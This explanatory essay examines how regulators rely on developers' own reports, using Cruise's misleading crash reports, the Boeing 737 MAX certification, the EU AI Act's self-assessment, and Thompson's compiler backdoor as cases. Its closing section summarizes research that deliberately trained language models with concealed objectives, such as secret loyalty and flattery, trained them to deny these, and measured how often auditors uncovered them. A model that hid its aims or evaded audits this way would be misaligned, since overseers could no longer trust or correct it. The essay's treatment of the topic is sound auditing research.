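Cruise later accepted a harsher account than its lawyers at Quinn Emanuel had given. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and report on its compliance for three years, and in return prosecutors deferred the charge. Cruise can no longer present the report as an innocent mistake. But the admission does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong about each employee, because a company facing a charge has reasons to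 settle whatever its employees intended.

Two regulators also imposed penalties. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. All three penalties, about $2.1 million together, were for what Cruise had reported or failed to report. SFist reports that Cruise paid the woman $8 million in a settlement for her injury.

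### Which failure did more to end the authorization

Either of the DMV's grounds would have been enough for a suspension, so the order alone does not show which mattered more. The timing suggests that Cruise's lack of candour did. NHTSA had the full video on 3 October and opened an investigation on the 16th. The DMV had it by the 13th but let the cars run for another eleven days. At a meeting on the 16th, DMV officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and on the 23rd a consultant told Cruise that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video. But agencies also need time to reach a decision, and NHTSA had no power over a state permit.

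The DMV's conditions for returning the permits, however, were mostly about safety rather than disclosure. The DMV sent Cruise eight requests, and five of them were about safety, such as the cause of the crash and how Cruise had tested its changes. Only two were about why Cruise had not shared complete data at first and what it had changed since. In the last, the DMV asked for everything Cruise had given NHTSA for its investigation.

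The two failures also made each other worse. If the car's behaviour had been the only problem, a tested repair might have solved it within weeks. But the DMV would have needed evidence from Cruise that the repair worked, and Cruise had just given it reason to doubt such evidence. Cruise's lack of candour probably did more than the car's behaviour to keep the fleet off the road, though the behaviour was enough to justify removing it. In June 2024, months after Cruise reported its update, the CPUC said the company's passenger permit would stay suspended and gave no date for its return, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

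Cruise never reopened its driverless service to the public. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Those reasons were commercial, but Cruise was in a poor position to compete after more than a year without driverless passengers.

### Why the earlier record lost weight

Cruise said that the October crash was the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. When its engineers asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. That record was the same after the DMV found out about the dragging, but the DMV had good reason to give it less weight.

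A record with few injuries is evidence of safety only if injuries would have shown up in it. Outsiders could assume before October that Cruise reported its crashes fully, but afterwards they knew that the company had left out the worst part of what its car did in the most serious crash in its history. The reporting procedure had no reliable way to catch an omission, since the paralegal could decide alone that a follow-up needed no changes. If earlier reports followed a similar procedure, they could have similar gaps.

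According to NHTSA's order, when Cruise reviewed its reports to the agency, it amended four other reports to add necessary details about the role or performance of the driving system. NHTSA's October investigation also cited four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which had appeared only on social media. Cruise may not have had to report those two, because the reporting rule covers only crashes that cause injury or property damage. Even so, they show that a count of reported crashes could miss behaviour that worried the regulator.

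Whether Cruise was careless or dishonest affects how much of what it reported is in doubt. Carelessness leaves gaps more or less at random, so a reader could allow for them by assuming the true figures are somewhat worse. A dishonest company removes the most damaging facts first, which makes the remaining facts a poor guide to what is missing. Quinn Emanuel's finding eases this doubt somewhat, but Cruise's admission to the prosecutors brings much of it back.

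The doubt applies less to deaths, which would have been hard to hide because police, hospitals and witnesses would have known about them. Minor injuries, near misses and the details of what the software did were much easier to leave out. Even in October, people at the scene could have worked out part of the truth. A Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could tell the car had moved by comparing video from before the impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up.

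The doubt also applies to the repair. Exponent inspected the car and met Cruise's engineers, but it relied on the company's data and said it could not guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. Its analysis is still useful because it explains in detail why the car moved and is unflattering to Cruise. Its value as an independent check, though, is limited by the quality of the records Cruise gave it.

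### Whether the passengers had consented

Cruise's passengers could not inspect its software, so they relied largely on trust in the company and the state when they consented to a ride. Whether deception undermined that consent depends on which kinds of deception can invalidate consent.

In his 2013 article *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty argues that deceiving someone into sex voids her consent whenever the deception hides a deal breaker, meaning something that would have led her to refuse, whether or not other people would find it important. Applied to rides, his view implies that a passenger has not validly consented if the company hid a fact that would have led her to decline the ride.

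On a narrower view, which common-law courts have traditionally applied to fraud, deception voids consent only if it misleads someone about what she is agreeing to. A passenger who agrees to go to the airport has not consented to the ride if the driver intends to take her somewhere else. If he takes her to the airport after lying about his driving record, he has wronged her, but her consent is still valid.

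Each view has an awkward result. Under the broad view, a passenger's consent could be void because the company lied about which football team its chief executive supports, if the passenger cared enough about that. Under the narrow view, her consent could be valid even though the company lied about the brakes.

A passenger who rode in September, before the collision, was in a car with the same fault, but there is no evidence that Cruise knew about it. She is in the position of Dougherty's patient in 1900, whose researcher disclosed every danger he knew of, and her consent was valid on both views. The exception would be a passenger who relied on safety claims that the incomplete reports had made look better, and who would have refused if the reports had been complete. What the September passenger learned on 24 October mainly affects whether she would have good reason to ride again.

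By 4 October, after the collision but before the suspension, Cruise knew what its car had done, had decided to keep the fleet running and had told reporters that the car stopped at once. On the broad view, the consent of a passenger who rode that day was valid only if she would still have ridden had she known the truth. Cruise could not tell which passengers would have, so it could not know whose consent was valid. From 6 October the position was less clear, because *Forbes* reported a local politician's claim about the dragging, and a passenger who had read and believed it was no longer deceived.

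On the narrow view, both passengers had consented, because they asked for a driverless ride and got one. This view is more plausible here than in the brakes case, because the fault mainly endangered people outside the car and may hardly have changed the passenger's own risk. But she did lose the chance to refuse a ride in a car that might drag someone else.

In later work on disclosure, Dougherty asks whether a party has breached a duty to help someone decide, and this test avoids both awkward results. Cruise had no duty to tell anyone its chief executive's favourite team. But once it had given the public a false description of how its car behaved, it had a duty to correct it, and it could not rely on the consent of passengers who rode because the description was left uncorrected. Quinn Emanuel found no plan to deceive regulators, but that matters little on this view, since Cruise's leaders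 knowingly left the public description uncorrected.

**The regulator.** The DMV had issued its permits before the crash, so the omission on 3 October could only have influenced its decision to leave them in force. On the broad view, Cruise lacked valid authorization during those three weeks if the DMV would have suspended the permits sooner had it known. That is likely but not certain, given how long the DMV waited after receiving the video. The narrow view comes closer to the broad one here than it does for passengers, because the DMV was authorizing cars that it considered safe for public operation, and that safety includes what a car does after hitting someone.

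Under California's rules, the DMV can suspend a permit because the company misrepresented safety information, whether or not this changed any of the DMV's decisions. The suspension takes effect on the date of the order, so Cruise's authorization legally lapsed on 24 October and its earlier rides remained authorized. This is a sensible rule for a public permit, because thousands of people had relied on Cruise's permit and none of them could have known about the omission.

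The state, like the passenger on 4 October, was relying on Cruise's word, though she may have thought the state's permit gave her a separate reason to get in. Cruise's head of global government affairs seems to have realized this on 16 October, when she wrote to colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate".

The woman under the car had not consented to share the street with driverless cars and, unlike a passenger, could not have declined, so the state's authorization was the only one that covered her. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) records that the city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before it let the companies expand, which would have made that authorization stricter. For pedestrians, misleading the DMV was therefore worse than misleading passengers, because nobody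 else could refuse on their behalf.

### Safety data that outsiders can check

Waymo, which kept its permits, publishes much more about its safety than Cruise did. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo also puts its crash data online, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. But the crash counts come from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA and the mileage from its own records, and reviewers and readers can't find a crash that is missing from both the reports and the data.

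Insurance claims are a better check, because people hit by a car usually have a reason to file one. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo still supplied the mileage, and inflating it would make the claim rate look lower. But if its cars were no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than twelvefold to produce the 92 percent reduction. That reduction is therefore credible even to readers with considerable doubts about the company, whereas a 10 percent reduction could result from a small overstatement.

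Neither kind of data covers dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses stopped for children at least 19 times. The evidence came from cameras on the buses, which Waymo did not control. The company recalled its software in December.

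## When the regulator relies on the developer: the Boeing 737 MAX and the European AI Act

California's regulators relied on Cruise for its account of a single crash, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on aircraft makers for much more. It lets their employees make some of the findings that an aircraft's approval is based on. This arrangement let through a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX that killed 346 people.

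The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), did not use machine learning. It moved part of the aircraft's tail without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed. The case is still relevant to AI because pilots and passengers relied on the FAA's certificate, much as a patient relies on the FDA's approval of a diagnostic system she cannot inspect.

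### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in certain flight conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

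The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this led to two crashes. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The sensor gave false readings, and on the next flight MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

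On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Good Morning America reported that Congress requires the FAA to run a programme that delegates part of certification to manufacturers. The travel blog View from the Wing outlines how it works in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*. The FAA sets the safety standards and decides which tasks to delegate. Boeing's engineers supply designs and test data to a separate unit of Boeing employees, who determine on the FAA's behalf whether the data show compliance. The FAA supervises and audits that unit.

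The members of this unit, whom the House committee calls authorized representatives, make their findings for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower figure would be a concern, because the FAA had no one else checking many of these findings.

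Boeing also had a strong financial reason to keep certification simple. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the FAA's decision could cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest bought them all. A new system that could move the stabilizer by itself was an obvious reason to require the training.

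### What the FAA was not told

The committee found several occasions on which Boeing staff knew or decided something important about the aircraft and the FAA did not hear of it:

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the committee found about the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared this, though at least four representatives knew |
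| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and training; a representative agreed | No evidence that the representative passed this on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed | The officials who let Boeing drop MCAS from the pilots' manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
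| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about MCAS countering the pilot and about faulty sensor readings | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet | A representative who knew took no action to inform the FAA |

The events of March 2016 show how a regulator can misunderstand what it is authorizing. Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual hours after its managers had approved the redesign. The FAA officials who agreed had the earlier, weaker version in mind, so they based their decision on a description that no longer fitted the aircraft. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

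Boeing broke no rule in some of these cases. It told the committee that it did not have to share the internal documents recording the 10-second response. A developer can therefore meet its reporting duties and still leave its regulator unaware of a danger, if whoever wrote those duties did not foresee what the regulator would need to know.

The House committee also found that the FAA's offices communicated poorly with each other, that the agency asked too few questions, and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Its chair, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a separate audit by the Department of Transportation's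 inspector general (OIG) supported the report's central point. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the audit found Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

FAA engineers might not have caught the fault even if they had made every finding themselves. In its own guidance, the FAA assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. An FAA engineer who applied that guidance would have accepted Boeing's reasoning unless she also tested real pilots. Boeing's judgment also partly determined how closely the FAA looked, because classifying MCAS as critical to safety would have brought more scrutiny, and Boeing had not done so.

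On the other hand, the people checking the aircraft had enough expertise to find the fault. One Boeing representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and concerns raised in June 2016 came close to predicting both crashes. But these people worked for a company that could dismiss their concerns, and they did not take them to the FAA.

The passengers on the Lion Air flight had good reason to trust the FAA, which had an excellent safety record, even though it did not deserve their trust in this matter. The airline had not been careless in relying on the FAA's certificate when it sold them tickets, since Boeing had not told it about MCAS either. But Boeing could hardly use the passengers' consent to justify exposing them to a danger it had seen in its own simulator. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, passengers were relying on a regulator that had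 learned of the redesign and knew much more than it had in October, but had still not grounded the aircraft.

### Many approvals, one set of findings

Airlines in many countries flew the 737 MAX, and each country's regulator had accepted it. But aviation authorities usually accept the certificate of the country where an aircraft is made after a limited review of their own, so these approvals provided less independent support than they appeared to. If Boeing's findings were wrong, most of the approvals were wrong too.

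After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. They did not need Boeing's data to act, because it was public knowledge that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months in similar circumstances.

European and Canadian regulators then did their own reviews, including test flights, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. The European agency added some conditions. For example, it expressly allowed pilots to stop a false stall warning that shakes the control column, and barred the autopilot from certain high-precision landings. These changes to the FAA's decision were modest, but a second approval is worth more when the second regulator could have found something different.

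The FAA's own retesting was less independent than it appeared. Staff of the then Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. The tests addressed the same question as the 2012 result that Boeing had withheld. A regulator that runs its own test can still be relying on the developer if the developer helps shape the outcome.

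### Delegation since the crashes

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate, while a type certificate approves the design itself. According to View from the Wing, the FAA never withdrew Boeing's other delegated powers.

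The change therefore addressed how Boeing built its aircraft more than how it had obtained approval for MCAS. An FAA inspector could have checked every 737 MAX built in 2018 without noticing the fault in MCAS, because MCAS was part of the design each aircraft was supposed to match.

The FAA took several attempts to return the power to Boeing. View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried in 2023, but that the inspector general found they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. That attempt ended in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May 2025, the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to act on the agency's behalf. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks.

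In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whether the FAA or Boeing had issued the certificates. Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) and Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026) reported that, as a result, Boeing would again certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA will continue to inspect and audit production.

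Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test a delegate. If the quality of the aircraft stays about the same from week to week, an inspector who overlooks faults will report fewer of them than a stricter colleague. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference it would have detected. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and they may behave differently now that the comparison is over. And because the trial concerned finished aircraft, it is not evidence that a Boeing representative would now report a worry about a new design.

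### How much an independent check adds

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what a person loses when a regulator adopts the developer's findings. Suppose 80 percent of a certain kind of system are safe. The developer tests each system and reports a pass for 95 percent of the safe ones and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 760 safe and 60 unsafe ones pass, so a system that passes has a 92.7 percent chance of being safe (760 out of 820).

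An independent regulator then examines those 820 systems itself and approves 90 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. That leaves 684 safe systems and 12 unsafe ones, so an approved system has a 98.3 percent probability of being safe.

A second regulator adopts the developer's report in nine cases out of ten and does the same examination in the other. It approves 99 percent of the safe systems that passed (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 92 percent of the unsafe ones (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), so its approval raises the probability that a system is safe only to 93.2 percent.

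Now suppose that the developer's report turns out to be worthless, because the developer would have passed every system. The figures then change as follows:

| What a person has to go on | Chance that the system is safe | The same, if the developer's report is worthless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's report alone | 92.7% | 80.0% |
| The report and an independent regulator's approval | 98.3% | 94.7% |
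| The report and approval from a regulator that usually adopts it | 93.2% | 81.1% |

When the developer is exposed, someone who relied on the independent regulator loses less than 4 percentage points of confidence. Someone who relied on the regulator that depends on the developer loses about 12, which leaves her confidence close to what it would have been with no evidence. She may have believed that the developer and the regulator each supported her decision, but the regulator's approval adds little support once the developer is exposed.

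More regulators of this kind would not help much. If another regulator adopted the first one's approval nine times in ten, the probability would rise from 93.2 to 93.6 percent. It would take 21 such regulators to add as much as one independent regulator. The many national approvals of the 737 MAX had roughly this problem.

The figure of 98.3 percent also depends on the regulator being as likely to catch an unsafe system that fooled the developer as any other unsafe system. But the systems that fooled the developer may have the faults that are hardest to find, or the regulator may share the developer's mistaken assumptions, as the FAA did about the four seconds. If the regulator approved half of those systems instead of a fifth, the probability would fall to 95.8 percent.

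A regulator that relies on developers could make its approval more useful by saying which systems it had examined. A person who knew that her system was among the tenth it had examined could be 98.3 percent confident in it, and everyone else would know that they had only the developer's report.

### What the European mark attests

The European Union's AI Act will require a CE marking, the sign of conformity that toys and electrical goods already carry, on every AI system that it classes as high-risk. The company responsible is the provider, which will usually be the developer. Before selling the system, the provider must have it assessed against the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Who carries out the assessment depends on the system:

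| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Systems used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance | The provider or an outside body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside body |
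| Products such as medical devices, or their safety components, that already need outside assessment under product-safety law | The outside body that assesses the product |

A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the system was developed and will be monitored as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and adds the mark. For most of the uses in the Act's list, the mark means that the provider takes legal responsibility for its claim to have met the requirements, not that any authority has looked at the system.

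Member states designate the outside bodies. These bodies start with the provider's documentation, but they can demand more evidence and, where appropriate, must run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. The independence of their check depends on how often they run their own tests. When such a body has taken part, its identification number follows the mark, which gives a buyer some of the information that the calculation showed to be useful. The number is less useful to a job applicant, because the employer buys the system and the applicant may never see the mark.

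The provider also has some say in whether the rules for high-risk systems apply. It may conclude that a system on the Act's list poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons, and the exception does not cover systems that profile people. Boeing's classification of MCAS shows the danger of relying on a developer's judgment, because one that underestimates a system's risk also reduces the scrutiny that might have corrected the mistake.

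*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats the mark as a rule of thumb for people who cannot assess a system themselves, with regulators overseeing the accuracy of the certification behind it. For self-assessed systems, most of that oversight comes after the sale. National market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and data, and in some circumstances its source code, and can order it to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. Providers must report serious incidents to these authorities. A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and one that gives the authorities misleading information faces up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

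These powers work mainly by making the provider report more honestly. Suppose that fear of a fine led the developer in the calculation to pass only 15 percent of its unsafe systems instead of 30. Its report alone would then raise the probability of safety to 96.2 percent, more than the dependent regulator achieved. But the effect depends on how likely the provider thinks it is to be caught. If it puts the chance that the authorities will discover a false declaration at 5 percent, a fine of €15 million costs it €750,000 on average, and it may expect to lose more than that by delaying a product for six months.

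The mark is not yet compulsory for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, nobody can know how strictly the authorities will check self-assessed systems.

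### Whether an acceptable risk makes a system trustworthy

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to the idea behind the mark, arguing that the EU equates a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. They were writing about the 2021 proposal, but the final Act keeps the wording they criticize, requiring that the risks remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable".

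The Act mostly leaves developers, who profit from selling their systems, to decide questions of values as well as engineering, such as how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject. Part of Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's objection is that this approach is paternalistic, because experts decide on behalf of the people who bear the risk, and that the proposed Act gave those people no defined role. The final Act partly meets this criticism. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and people have a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but both rights apply only once a system is in use.

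They also object to drawing a sharp line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems before sale. In their view, trustworthiness must be established and maintained over time, through repeated controls, communication and accountability, and it belongs to the institutions that use a system as well as to the system. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, similarly argue that regulation should define trustworthy AI across everyone involved in making it. The 737 MAX supports the view that trustworthiness must be maintained over time, because the version of MCAS that the FAA officials had in mind was not the one that flew. The Act does require monitoring after sale, and a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a system, so it is less static than the criticism suggests. However, a person looking at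 the mark cannot see any of this.

A risk can also be acceptable overall without giving a particular person good reason to trust the system. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt note that groups with a history of suffering discrimination may reasonably distrust signs of trustworthiness that others accept. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 4 percent of qualified applicants, and its provider judges this acceptable. That average could combine a rate of 3 percent for nine-tenths of them with a rate of 13 percent for the rest. Unless the provider has tested for such differences and corrected them, an applicant from the smaller group has good reason to distrust the system despite the mark.

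The objection is a reason not to treat a decision about acceptable risk as proof that people ought to trust the system, especially when the company that made the decision also sells the product. Regulators can still use acceptable risk, because no aircraft, drug or hiring system is free of risk and somebody has to decide how much to allow.

### The case for letting providers assess themselves

The best argument for self-assessment is that developers know their systems better than anyone. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt report this as the rationale for the EU's approach, and add that outside auditors able to certify compliance had yet to emerge. The Act limits the role of outside bodies, at least for an initial phase, and gives the current experience of professional certifiers as one reason. If few competent assessors exist, requiring one for every system would cause long delays or superficial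 approvals that people mistook for independent ones.

Aviation still faces the same shortage after decades of experience. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers, so the FAA could not reproduce Boeing's technical organisation. Even a much larger FAA would have to accept much of Boeing's work.

This is a good reason to let developers run most of the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide which results the regulator sees or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An authority with a small staff could require developers to hand over every test in which a system failed, and could repeat a few of the most important ones. Had the FAA received the 2012 simulator result, it could have acted on it without thousands of engineers.

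Self-assessment is also easier to defend when faults soon become visible to someone who will report them. Authorities can then correct a provider's mistakes after the sale, and the provider knows they can. Aircraft faults are visible in this way, although 346 people died before regulators acted on the 737 MAX's. The faults of a hiring system are much harder to see. An applicant it wrongly rejects usually learns only that she did not get the job, so she has no reason to complain to an authority.

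## Checking a model for hidden aims: can a system be vouched for without its maker?

With enough engineers, the FAA itself could have examined the 737 MAX instead of relying on Boeing's findings. But inspecting a design only helps if the finished product matches it, and in software the tool that builds a program can add something the design does not contain. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

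### A fault that the source code does not show

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions the computer runs. Someone who inspects a program usually reads the source and assumes the binary does the same thing.

Thompson disproved this assumption using the C compiler, which is itself written in C. He first altered it so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both alterations into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After building one altered compiler, he could delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who then used that compiler to build a new one from the clean source got another altered compiler.

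Compilers pass on harmless information in the same way. To add a symbol for the vertical tab, Thompson had to write its character code, 11, into the compiler's source once. After compiling it, he could remove the number from the source, because the binary contained it and would pass it on to every later version.

He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. That resembles the view that trust in a machine is really trust in its makers. But in his example, the programmers who wrote the login program could be entirely honest. The threat came from whoever had built the compiler, and most users don't know who that is.

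### What a second compiler can show

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried his attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Wheeler then describes a way to detect such attacks, based on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose an auditor suspects compiler A and has its source code, as well as a second compiler, T, from elsewhere.

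1. She compiles A's source with A and checks that the result is identical to A. If A cannot reproduce itself, the later comparison will not work.
2. She compiles A's source with T. The result should behave like A, although its instructions will differ because T translates in its own way.
3. She uses that result to compile A's source again. The output should now match A bit for bit.

A played no part in the last two steps, so it could not have inserted anything. If the output matches, the source accurately describes A. If the output differs, either A contains something that its source does not show or one of the method's assumptions has failed. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with gcc, a widely used compiler, as T.

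T can contain malicious code, as long as that code would not affect this particular comparison in the way A's hidden code would. Wheeler therefore prefers a T that was written by different people, existed before A, and has never been compiled by any version of A. Using an older version of A as T is a weaker check, because an attacker may have tampered with an ancestor that both versions share.

Suppose, for illustration, that any second compiler has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying code that would spoil the comparison. The chance that three unrelated compilers all carry such code is 1 in a million. If all three descend from the same compiler, the chance may still be close to 1 in 100. The national approvals of the 737 MAX also weren't independent of one another.

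The method still requires trust, but it lets people choose whom to rely on. Wheeler suggests that trusted organisations could run the comparison and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies a file, for each binary they have checked. A user who distrusts one organisation could ask another. The developer would have to show the source to whoever runs the check, but would not have to publish it. A match makes the source worth reading, but the source could still be harmful.

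### Why trained models need a different kind of check

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer writes the training program, but nobody writes the rules that the model ends up following, and nobody can reliably determine its behaviour by inspecting the weights.

The nearest equivalent to source code is the training program and the training data. An outsider who had both could try to train the model again, but large training runs are expensive and hard to repeat exactly, and Wheeler's comparison needs identical results. Even an exact match would show only that this data had produced these weights. A programmer can look for a malicious instruction in source code, but someone who reads the training data still has to work out what a model would learn from it, so auditors have to investigate the model itself.

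To find out how well their methods work, auditors need a model whose hidden aim somebody already knows. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed objective and had four teams with different access investigate it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective. The team limited to an API, which let it send the model requests and receive answers but not look inside it, failed to uncover the objective.

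A contest between a few teams can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, or show whether the weights or the data mattered more. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later Anthropic project, replayed the game many times with AI agents as the auditors. It reports that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search tool for the model's training data were key to winning.

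Anthropic supplied the material that both kinds of tool needed, and it had every reason to do so because it had planted the objective itself. A developer that wanted to keep an objective secret would have reason to withhold data, and an auditor might not notice what was missing. The game therefore shows what outsiders can find with an honest developer's help, but not whether they can check a developer they distrust.

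### How often automated auditors succeed

The automated investigator solved the Marks game 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Both figures may overstate the investigator's ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

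At such detection rates, a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of having a hidden aim, and that her method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 13 percent of hidden aims, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 18 percent. If it detects 42 percent, the chance falls to about 13 percent, and if it detects 90 percent, to about 2 percent.

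Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on a wider range of models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58.0 percent with its best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text. The scoring was lenient, since the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, whereas a regulator given ten guesses would still have to work out which to believe.

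The best tools did not look inside the model. Those that did helped modestly on some models and made results worse on others, which seems to conflict with the Marks game. The likely explanation is that the agent used the tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover useful evidence without the agent drawing the right conclusion from it, so their result does not show that access to a model's internals is worthless. The agent also could not search the training data, which had helped so much in the Marks game.

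The agent's success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned it from sample conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to confess. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained a model can't tell which of these success rates applies to the audit.

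Goyal and colleagues measured how far more data and computing power can make up for limited access. The answer depended on the task:

- To estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing inside it.
- To detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different input, they needed access to the model's internals.
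- To detect lies by four large language models, they needed the first step of access to the internal layers, and extra data and computing power helped modestly.

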